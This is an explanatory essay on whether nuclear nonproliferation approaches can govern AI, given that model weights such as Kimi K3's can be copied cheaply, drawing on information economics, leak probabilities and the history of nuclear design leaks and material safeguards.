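# Near-zero copying costs and the limits of physical precedents for controlling AI

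## AI model weights as files that can be copied

Nonproliferation policy aims to stop a dangerous capability from reaching more holders. States developed it mainly for nuclear weapons, and people who worry about the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence often propose borrowing from it. But a trained AI model is a computer file that can be stored on a disk from an ordinary shop, and whoever holds it can copy it without using up the original. Uranium, by contrast, has to be mined, enriched and stored under guard. People disagree about how much of the nuclear approach applies to AI given this difference.

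### Weights, training and inference

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and predicts which piece of text should come next. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine its behaviour, and the largest models have trillions of them. A single weight means nothing to a reader. The model consists of all its weights and a comparatively short program that tells a computer how to multiply and add them.

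Training is the computation that produces the weights, which the developer stores on a disk as a list of numbers. Developers start with random numbers and have the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. They then adjust every weight slightly, in whichever direction would have made the right token more likely, and go on to the next passage. Our World in Data puts the training data of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at almost 13 trillion tokens, or over 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Developers then adjust the weights further to refine the model for particular kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, that gains in capability increasingly come from this later work. The computing is done on accelerators, which are chips built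 for this sort of arithmetic, such as data-centre GPUs.

Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. The weights don't change, and the computer runs the model once for each token of output. Developers have found that a model does better on hard problems in mathematics or programming when it uses more computation at this stage to write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues count this among the main sources of recent progress. What a model can do therefore depends on its user's hardware as well as on the weights file.

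### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text and receive replies. Users never receive the weights. The provider can refuse a request, keep logs, close an account or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way.

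An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. After the download, the developer has no technical role in what happens on the user's machines. The user can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new material to change its behaviour.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a recent and very large example. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026. They are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. "Open-source" is a loose description. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company for keeping to the term "open weight", since the licence has conditions that open-source licences do not. A business that sells access to models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement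 with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially, though nothing in the file enforces this legal condition.

A model can be both open-weight and hosted. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its own API at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, mostly at the same price. Generating answers takes much more computing capacity than copying the weights. Moonshot ran short of that capacity and stopped taking new subscribers, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

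### How large the file is and how fast it moves

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. They are stored in the MXFP4 format, which uses about 4 bits per parameter. At 8 bits to the byte, the weights take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The files on Hugging Face are somewhat larger, at 1.56 TB on release day according to Willison. GrEarl, a Hugging Face user who converted them to another format, lists the originals in *Kimi-K3-GGUF* at 1,453.8 gibibytes (a binary unit that computers often use), which is also 1.56 TB.

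The design of the model accounts for most of the gap. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks of weights, called experts, but uses only 16 of them for any one token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces arithmetic but not storage, because the next token may use different experts. By GrEarl's count, the experts hold 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters. MXFP4 adds a shared 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, so the average is 4.25 bits per weight and the experts take up about 1.45 TB. If the remaining 60 billion parameters are stored in an ordinary 16-bit format, they add 0.12 TB, bringing the total to within 0.01 TB of the measured size.

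At full line speed, the file takes about a day and a half to transfer over a 100 Mbit/s connection, which many households have. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, common in data centres and universities, it takes about 20 minutes. The table also gives times for a smaller version that GrEarl made.

| Connection | Original files (1.56 TB) | GrEarl's reduced version (0.93 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 35 hours | 21 hours |
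| 1 Gbit/s | 3.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |

Real transfers run slower than this, since servers and networks seldom deliver their full rate to one user, but the order of magnitude holds.

The reduced version shows how little an outsider needs to copy and alter a model. GrEarl cut most of the weights from about 4 bits to between 2 and 3, and had the current build online by 28 July, the day after Moonshot's release. That build's conversion took 38.5 minutes and, by GrEarl's estimate, cost $7.66 in computing. The weights differ from the originals by about 28% on a standard measure of average error, and GrEarl had no benchmark to show how much worse the model's answers are. GrEarl also had no machine that could run the result, so the first report of the full model working came from another user, who had access to a cloud server with eight data-centre accelerators.

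Installing the original takes no special skill either. Moonshot AI's repository page, *Kimi-K3*, lists two commands that install the serving software and download and start the model. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run them.

### The price of a copy and the price of the original

A disk that could hold Kimi K3 was still an ordinary purchase in 2026, although drives were unusually expensive. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* attributes the high prices to the construction of AI data centres, and reports that a 4 TB hard drive cost about $240, up from about $120 a year earlier. In late November, Roach (2026), in *The SSD crisis is being defeated*, found 1 and 2 TB solid-state drives on sale for less than $0.15 per gigabyte, which puts a 2 TB drive below $300. Creative Bloq's *Black Friday might be your last chance for a while* (2026) lists a pocket-sized 2 TB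 drive at a sale price of $349.99. Slower disks were cheaper still. Xataka's *Discos duros, SSD y tarjetas microSD rebajados por Black Friday* (2026) lists a 5 TB external hard drive at €176.73, which has room for three copies of the model at about €59 each.

Training costs are harder to establish, because companies rarely publish them and because "the cost of a model" can mean either the cost of the final training run, which produces the released weights, or that cost plus the cost of the experiments, discarded models and data preparation that came before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released. *The price of the frontier*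 (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of single training runs up to July 2026. By those estimates, the most expensive run to that date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

Staff account for much of the cost of developing frontier models, alongside computing. An older Epoch AI study found that staff made up 29–49% of the cost, hardware 47–67% and energy only 2–6%. Spending has grown considerably since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter, though that sum covers serving customers as well as training.

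OpenAI's final runs of 2024 thus cost as much as some 1.7 million of Roach's 2 TB drives. This comparison uses OpenAI's spending but the file size of a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company that may well have spent far less. MiniMax, a smaller developer that is also Chinese, spent $141 million on research computing over about a year. Denain and Wu attribute 22.6% of that to final runs, or about $32 million, which would still buy more than 100,000 drives. Somebody who copies the finished weights pays for neither the final run nor the failed experiments before it.

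Making one copy of a model costs a person almost nothing, but offering the model to the public requires someone to pay for storage and traffic. QuantTrio, a group that publishes another reduced version of Kimi K3, asks for donations on its *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* page, saying that large models are expensive to host.

### The argument that control must fail

Figures like these underlie a common argument that nonproliferation-style governance is hopeless for AI. The strict form of the argument has five premises. If premises 1 to 3, which are about the copies, hold, nobody can control AI by controlling the files. Premises 4 and 5 address the obvious reply that governments could control something else instead. Nuclear policy has had a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or necessary step that a government can block. A bomb needs fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains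 its chain reaction. According to the argument, AI has no equivalent.

1. **Once a model exists, a further copy costs almost nothing.** This is false if making or keeping a working copy takes money or equipment that most would-be holders cannot get.
2. **Copies will reach people the maker did not choose.** This is false if developers can keep the weights of a dangerous model from thieves, and from leaks by their own staff, for as long as the danger lasts.
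3. **A copy that is out cannot be locked, outlawed or called back.** One working counterexample would refute this: a technical lock that holds against the person who has the file, a ban that most holders obey, or a recall that removes most of the copies.
4. **Nonproliferation has worked by controlling scarce material.** This is false if past successes rested mainly on something else, such as treaties, secrecy or the difficulty of the work, or if governments have held back a dangerous capability whose materials were easy to buy.
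5. **AI has no such material.** This is false if training a model, or running it at a useful scale, requires a physical input that few can make and that governments can track.

The conclusion is that nonproliferation-style governance cannot work for AI. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI will be harder to contain than uranium, or that controls will delay proliferation by only a few years. Someone can hold either of those weaker views while rejecting one or more of the five premises.

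## Why information is hard to control once it exists

Premises 1 and 2 rest on the general claim that information, once produced, is cheap to copy and tends to spread. Economists have studied this for more than sixty years, mostly because it makes information hard to sell.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. It is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Romer's paper on economic growth, *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), explains that rivalry depends only on the technology, that is, on what kind of thing the good is. Excludability also depends on the law, so a new lock or statute can change it.

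| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A disk drive in its owner's house | A space in a shopping-centre car park |
| **Nonrival** | Program code under copyright or encryption | Basic scientific research |

A parking space is rival because it holds only one car, but Romer counts it as effectively nonexcludable because policing it would cost too much relative to its value. A barrier would make the space excludable, but it would still be rival. The weights of a hosted AI model are nonrival and excludable. If the developer publishes them, they stop being excludable, even though the file hasn't changed. No lock or law can make the weights rival, so governments and companies can only try to keep them excludable.

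Computers have made information harder to control in some ways and easier in others. *Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019), a research review, lists five costs that fall when information is stored as bits: finding it, copying it, transporting it, tracking what people do, and verifying who can be trusted. Lower search, copying and transport costs help a file spread. Lower tracking and verification costs can help whoever wants to control it, since the provider of a hosted model can log every request and check who its customers are. Goldfarb and Tucker therefore say that anyone can reproduce bits at almost no cost only where nobody makes a legal or technical effort to exclude them. But a provider can't log what people do with weights they have downloaded and run on their own machines.

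### The first copy and the rest

If the first copy of something costs F to produce and each later copy costs c, the average cost of q copies is approximately F/q + c. For a large AI model, F is the cost of training, assumed here to be $500 million, in line with Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive runs. The value of c is assumed to be $300, the price of a 2 TB drive.

| Copies (q) | Training cost per copy (F/q) | Disk (c) | Average cost |
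|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000,000 | $300 | $500,000,300 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $300 | $500,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $300 | $800 |
| 1,000,000,000 | $0.50 | $300 | $300.50 |

The exact value of F soon stops mattering. With MiniMax's $32 million in place of $500 million, a million copies would average $332 each.

Manufactured goods also have a fixed cost of design, but c, the cost of making each additional unit, is much larger. Romer imagines a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive. The firm then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. A competitor who steals the design still has to build a factory, while someone who copies a model's weights needs only a disk.

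Only the developer pays F, so the cost of training limits who can make a model of this kind from scratch but does not stop others from getting a copy. That cost also gives the developer a reason to charge much more than c, because Romer shows that a firm selling its product at the cost of one more unit would never recover what it spent on the design. Anyone else with a copy can then undercut the developer.

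### Every holder is a possible supplier

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that, without legal protection, the owner of a piece of information can't simply sell it on the open market, because any one buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and end the monopoly. Buyers also don't know what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

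Arrow concluded that the original possessor of information could keep an effective monopoly only by using the information and not selling it. A company that hosts a model does something close to this by selling access instead of copies. It also avoids having to reveal the information before a sale, since customers can try the model without receiving the weights. The protection is incomplete because, as Arrow pointed out, any productive use of information reveals some of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change firms. He expected legal rights to give only partial help, because it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

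*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) uses a formal model to show how quickly a seller can lose a monopoly on information. In the model's simplest version, one seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. Pairs meet at random times and split the gains from trade equally. If buyers can't resell the information, the seller gets 1/2 from each.

If buyers can resell, the first sale creates a second seller. Either seller may lose the remaining buyer to the other by holding out for a better price, while the buyer loses only a little time by waiting. The price of the second sale is therefore only 1/(2 + m) of the information's value, where m is the rate at which a pair meets divided by the rate at which they discount the future. For people who meet five times a year on average and discount the future at 5% a year, m is 100 and the price is just under 1% of the value.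 Buyers can foresee this, and each would rather wait than buy first, so the first price collapses too. The seller does best by choosing one buyer and refusing to deal with anyone else until that buyer has paid, which earns a good price once and almost nothing afterwards.

Ali and colleagues also found that the seller can collect from everyone by taking payment before releasing anything. The seller first sells worthless tokens to all the buyers but one. A buyer with a token avoids making the expensive first purchase and can get the information almost free later. This protects the seller's income, but everybody still ends up with the information.

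The model assumes that holders want to sell the information and lose nothing when others have it too. Ali and colleagues mention earlier work by Muto on buyers who do lose when others have it and may therefore not resell. An intelligence service or criminal group that had stolen an AI model's weights might well keep them to itself.

Holders can also become suppliers without meaning to, through theft or carelessness. If n holders each have an independent probability p of leaking the file over some period, the chance that nobody leaks is (1−p)^n. At p = 1%, this is 90% for 10 holders, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. If p is a yearly figure, time has the same effect as extra holders, so ten holders over ten years run the same risk as 100 holders over one year.

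Real holders differ in how likely they are to leak, and their leaks may not be independent. If 99 of the 100 have a 1% chance of leaking and the last has a 50% chance, the chance of no leak drops from 37% to about 18%. Shared weaknesses raise the chance of no leak if p stays the same. If all 100 holders depend on the same software, and the only danger is a flaw with a 1% chance of exposing all of them together, the chance of no leak is 99%. The calculation shows why the number of holders matters, but it can't give the risk for any actual model without evidence about p.

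Physical material is different even when the odds of theft are the same. Suppose 100 sites each store a kilogram of enriched uranium, and thieves have a 1% chance of success at each. The chance of at least one successful theft is 63%, the same as for the file. But each theft yields only one kilogram, and the owner can discover the loss by weighing what is left. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights has the complete model and can supply it to any number of other people. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice.

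### Secrets that have lasted

Some valuable information has stayed secret for a long time. The Coca-Cola formula is 139 years old, according to Buntz's *If a YouTuber can reverse-engineer Coke, is your trade secret safe?* (2026). The recipe is as nonrival as any file and would fit on a sheet of paper. Food Manufacture's *YouTuber claims to have ‘discovered’ Coca-Cola’s secret formula after painstaking research* (2026) reports that the ingredients travel in unlabelled containers from several facilities, where staff know only the bare essentials of what they are making. Few people therefore need to know the whole recipe, and customers don't need to know it at all.

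*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a rough idea of how much the number of people matters. Grimes modelled whether large conspiracies could stay hidden, using the same expression, (1−p)^n, where p is the chance that one person exposes the secret in one year. He estimated p from three scandals that insiders had revealed: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and faulty forensic work at the FBI.

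Grimes's lowest estimate of p, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, was about 4 in a million. At that rate, around 125 people could keep a secret for a century with a 5% risk of exposure. His highest estimate was 60 times as large, which would raise the risk to about 95%. The evidence is too weak to choose between them. The lowest estimate treats all 30,000 NSA employees as if they had known about PRISM, which makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are. But Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, which may bias the estimates in the other direction. Evidence from trade secrets is also skewed, because the ones that become famous are the ones that lasted.

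Outsiders can also work out a secret without a leak. In January 2026 Zach Armstrong, who makes videos under the name LabCoatz, published what he called a near replica of the Coca-Cola recipe. He and his collaborators had analysed the drink by mass spectrometry, which identifies substances by the mass and charge of their ions, and he then spent months adjusting the mixture. This illustrates Arrow's point that use reveals information, because the company can't sell the drink without giving chemists a sample to analyse. It is uncertain how close Armstrong came, and Storyboard18's *Did a YouTuber really decode Coca-Cola’s secret recipe?* notes that nobody has officially validated any attempt to reverse-engineer the drink.

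Nonrivalry makes it possible for information to spread but does not guarantee that it will. The second premise, that copies will reach people the maker did not choose, needs separate evidence about who has access to the weights and how hard others try to get them. A developer that hosts its model can sell access while keeping the weights secret, much as Coca-Cola sells its drink while keeping the recipe secret, but it gives up this advantage if it publishes the weights.

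### Copies need machines

In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002), the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reject the idea that information is nonrival in any sense that matters to an economy. They argue that an idea has economic value only when a person, a machine or a product embodies it. Their example is a computer program. Before anyone can use it, somebody has to spend time and resources putting a copy into a computer's memory, and while one person is using that copy, nobody else can use it.

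Romer had anticipated part of this objection. He called nonrivalry an idealisation and said his argument did not depend on whether copying was free or only very cheap. Boldrin and Levine reply that even a tiny copying cost can reverse the usual conclusions about how inventors earn money. In their model, people can make only a limited number of copies in a given period. Only one copy exists at first, and impatient customers will pay for it however quickly others can copy it later. An inventor with no patent or copyright can therefore recover the cost of the work if the price of that first copy is high enough.

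*Perfectly Competitive Innovation* was controversial, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Was Napster right?* reports that it "caught serious flak". The dispute is about whether inventors need legal monopolies, and settling it either way would not make a dangerous file much easier to contain. Suppose everyone who has Kimi K3, a 1.56 TB model, sends it to one new person at a time over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Each transfer takes about 3.5 hours, so the number of copies passes one million after 20 doublings, or about three days. Over 100 Mbit/s connections, it takes about a month. Real files don't spread this evenly, and most people have no use for a model this large, but copying time alone would delay the spread by only days or weeks.

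The point about using a copy matters more for AI. Romer contrasts a design, which any number of factories can use at once, with a person's ability to add, which that person can use in only one place at a time. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. Model weights are like the design, but a running model is more like the person, because each run takes up computing capacity that other work can't use at the same time. That is why Moonshot AI had to turn new subscribers away even though it could copy Kimi K3 as often as it liked.

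## Nuclear weapons: the designs spread, the material did not

A bomb design is information, and copying it costs as little as copying a weights file. A bomb also needs fissile material, and making that takes an industrial plant. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, about eighty years after the first test. The usual explanation for why so few have them is that the designs got out but governments kept hold of the material. This is the fourth premise of the argument against AI controls. There is good evidence that the designs got out, but the claim about the material is only partly right.

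### How the designs got out

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, tried to find out whether a country with no access to secrets could design one too. The US government had already published the general principles in 1945, in the Smyth Report on its wartime project. The laboratory hired three physicists, whom *Nth Country Experiment* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2019) describes as recent PhDs with little or no experience of nuclear physics. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in spring 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

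The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified records, has published the parts of the laboratory's reports that the government has released. The physicists could use anything in the open literature, along with unclassified computing and technical help, but not classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

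The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three and ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" on paper. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, judged that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it. Nobody built it, and the Department of Energy still withholds the technical conclusions, so people without a security clearance cannot check Frank's judgment.

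In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources, but the government said the article contained restricted data, the legal category for secret nuclear information. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin acknowledged a heavy presumption against banning anything before publication. But Judge Robert Warren blocked the article with a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March. His reason, quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, was that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

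Other publications then printed the information. The government abandoned the case, and the article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. But the information was fairly general. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, a textbook chapter, notes that none of the published articles gave precise details on how to design a weapon, and the Livermore physicists had seen no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion. The case is good evidence that a court can't suppress an idea that several people can piece together from public sources, but weaker evidence that it can't suppress detailed blueprints.

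Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer often called the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, ran a smuggling network that supplied blueprints to buyers. The Christian Science Monitor reports in *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?* that the network sold Libya a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a relatively basic warhead of Chinese design. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers from three of Khan's associates, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the computers' encrypted files came to over 1,000 megabytes and included designs for smaller, more sophisticated weapons. One thousand megabytes is roughly one fifteen-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3, and a household connection of 100 Mbit/s could transfer it in 80 seconds.

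Switzerland destroyed the documents and computer equipment in November 2007 while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, watched. International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up* reports that there were two tons of paper and dozens of computers, hard drives and disks. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, quotes the Swiss president as saying the files included detailed construction plans for nuclear weapons. The IAEA would neither confirm nor deny that there was a second, more advanced design, according to HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says*.

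The Swiss could destroy only the copies they had. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* relays a report that the design was also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The IAEA feared that some of the Khan network's electronic documents were still circulating, according to Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA*. Investigators had unusually good access. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* recounts that the Tinners had turned on the network in 2003 and helped the CIA break it up.

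### Why the material is hard to make

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) needed for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by just over 1%, so each step separates them only slightly and a plant has to repeat the process many times. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes an estimate by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit.

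The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. A reactor makes it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. The fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind thick shielding.

An appendix to the Livermore report estimated what building nuclear weapons would cost a small country. Producing 50 kg of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and plants for processing uranium and plutonium, which would cost about $60 million to build at the prices of the time. Running them would cost another $10 million or so a year, for several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. The appendix identified the plutonium as the major expense, rather than the design work or assembly.

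Facilities on this scale are hard to conceal, and so is the trade that supplies them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. It treats advanced AI chips as the closest equivalent, since training and running a large model both depend on them.

### How inspectors account for it

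A country may own an enrichment or reprocessing plant for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most members from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them use nuclear power, so the IAEA must check that nobody diverts material from civil plants to make bombs.

Inspectors measure nuclear material in significant quantities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and a bomb could use less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium. If the IAEA, which is chronically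 short of money, did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

How often inspectors visit also depends on how quickly a state could use the material it had taken. By the glossary's estimates, a state with all its facilities ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in spent fuel would take 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, would take 3 to 12 months.

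The accounting itself resembles a shop's stocktake. For each plant, or section of a plant, the inspectors compare the stock that the records imply with the stock that is there:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Where the material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies at a power reactor, inspectors can count them and the answer should be zero. In a reprocessing plant the plutonium is in liquids and powders, and every measurement of it has some error. The glossary puts the expected uncertainty of the whole balance at about 1% for a plant that reprocesses plutonium and 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant. An imaginary reprocessing plant that takes in 800 kg of plutonium over a year might report these figures:

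| | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50 kg |
| Receipts | 800 kg |
| Shipments | 795 kg |
| Closing stock according to the records | 55 kg |
| Closing stock as measured | 49 kg |
| **Unaccounted for** | **6 kg** |

If the uncertainty is 1% of the year's receipts, the standard deviation is 8 kg, so a gap of 6 kg is unremarkable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant where no one diverted material would show an apparent loss or gain of at least 6 kg in about 45% of years.

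Measurement error on this scale can also hide a theft. Suppose inspectors raise the alarm when the apparent loss exceeds 13 kg, which would happen by chance at an honest plant about one year in twenty. If someone has taken 8 kg, one significant quantity, the alarm will go off only about a quarter of the time. The chance of an alarm reaches 95% only when the theft is about 26 kg. At a plant a tenth of the size, the standard deviation would be 0.8 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be unmistakable. The method is therefore less reliable at large plants, and inspectors back it up with seals, surveillance and extra checks during the year.

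The method also works only on material that inspectors know about. In the 1990s, the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only in the 140 states that have accepted it. Most of the nuclear-armed states have narrower arrangements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards on specified items, and that the five weapon states recognised by the NPT volunteer selected facilities.

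### Skill that blueprints leave out

Leaked designs matter less if building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which the National Security Archive calls the classic exposition. They argued that designers depend on judgement they acquire by working with experienced colleagues, who review their proposals. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, the bomb would be partly uninvented, because anyone who wanted one later would have to redo much of the work, even with the old documents.

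The Livermore experiment supports both sides of this debate. Three newcomers, cut off from the laboratory's weapons designers, produced a design that Frank thought would work. This suggests that a simple bomb can be designed without an apprenticeship. But Frank didn't think just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quartile of American PhD physicists. He also doubted that stolen blueprints would pass on much understanding. And the experiment stopped before anyone had to make or assemble a part, which is where practical skill would matter most. Libya bought blueprints and never built a bomb, which fits the tacit-knowledge argument. But it never produced enough fissile material either, so either a lack of know-how or a lack of material could explain its failure.

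The argument is less reassuring when applied to AI. A paper describing how to train a model is like a bomb design, because its reader still needs skill and equipment to use it. The weights are more like the finished device, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the skill that went into training them.

### Centrifuges within reach of most states

Kemp, who teaches at MIT and once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, denies that fissile material is still hard to make. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that almost any state could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The state would need no foreign help and no goods that export controls could stop. In the passage that Milan quotes, he estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant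 able to supply one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. It would have little in common with the enormous early plants, and inspectors would find it very hard to detect.

Kemp's evidence comes from the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports the central finding in the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, which is that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research and development programme remains hard, and he thinks weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Allison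 and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could help states get better at concealing a programme faster than inspectors improve their methods, although they base this on simulated scenarios.

Jenkins reports that Kemp thinks controls slow a programme down by forcing a country to solve engineering problems alone, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. But Kemp objects to relying on them indefinitely. He wants governments to work on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a neighbour or a desire for status.

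A rival account gives supply controls more credit. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that most nuclear-armed states bought some of what they needed. Exporters competed for customers in the 1950s and 1960s, and buyers could play one off against another. The United States and the Soviet Union later cooperated to restrict what exporters could sell. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons in 1945–74 (2.3 per decade), two in 1975–90 (1.3 per decade) and one in 1991–2014 (0.4 per decade).

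The timing fits Gheorghe's theory, but it also fits others. The states that most wanted a bomb may have built theirs first. NPT membership also grew during the same years, so the treaty could have produced much the same figures.

### States that could have built the bomb and did not

Early forecasters expected many more nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 in all by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive, though Knox and Squassoni (2021) give his figure as up to 25 new ones. A secret Defense Department study earlier that year had given a lower figure of eight new nuclear states within a decade. According to Knox and Squassoni, the department thought that cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure might deter others.

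Of the eight countries Robichaud lists, China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. It's hard to argue that those last four couldn't have built them, since all were wealthy industrial countries and Sweden developed centrifuge technology independently. Pakistan and North Korea, which were much poorer and not on the list, also built nuclear weapons.

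Robichaud argues that the forecasters went wrong because they assumed that the barriers were technological. Most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against building one. The United States promised to defend allies that went without one, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Governments that tried anyway risked sanctions or air strikes on their reactors, like those in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud suspects that a shared norm against acquiring the weapons mattered even more. Kemp observes that many states seem content to be able to build a bomb without doing so.

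A weakness of this explanation is that one can say any state without a bomb chose not to have one. The choices also depended partly on the controls. Export restrictions made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and gave other governments time to find out and apply pressure. Inspections may have reduced demand too, since a government has less reason to start a weapons programme if it can see that its neighbour doesn't have one.

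### How much of the record material control explains

As a rough check, Jenkins puts the number of states with enrichment plants at twenty, and Gheorghe counts only ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons. At least ten states therefore learned to enrich uranium and never built a bomb. A plant built for reactor fuel shows that a state has mastered one of the hardest steps toward a weapon, even if it has no weapons programme, so a lack of material can't be the main reason these states have no bomb. For the many countries that never tried to make fissile material, the evidence doesn't show whether they were unable or uninterested. Material control clearly delayed some programmes and may have stopped a few in badly organised states, but it explains only part of why there are nine nuclear-armed states rather than the twenty or more that Kennedy feared.

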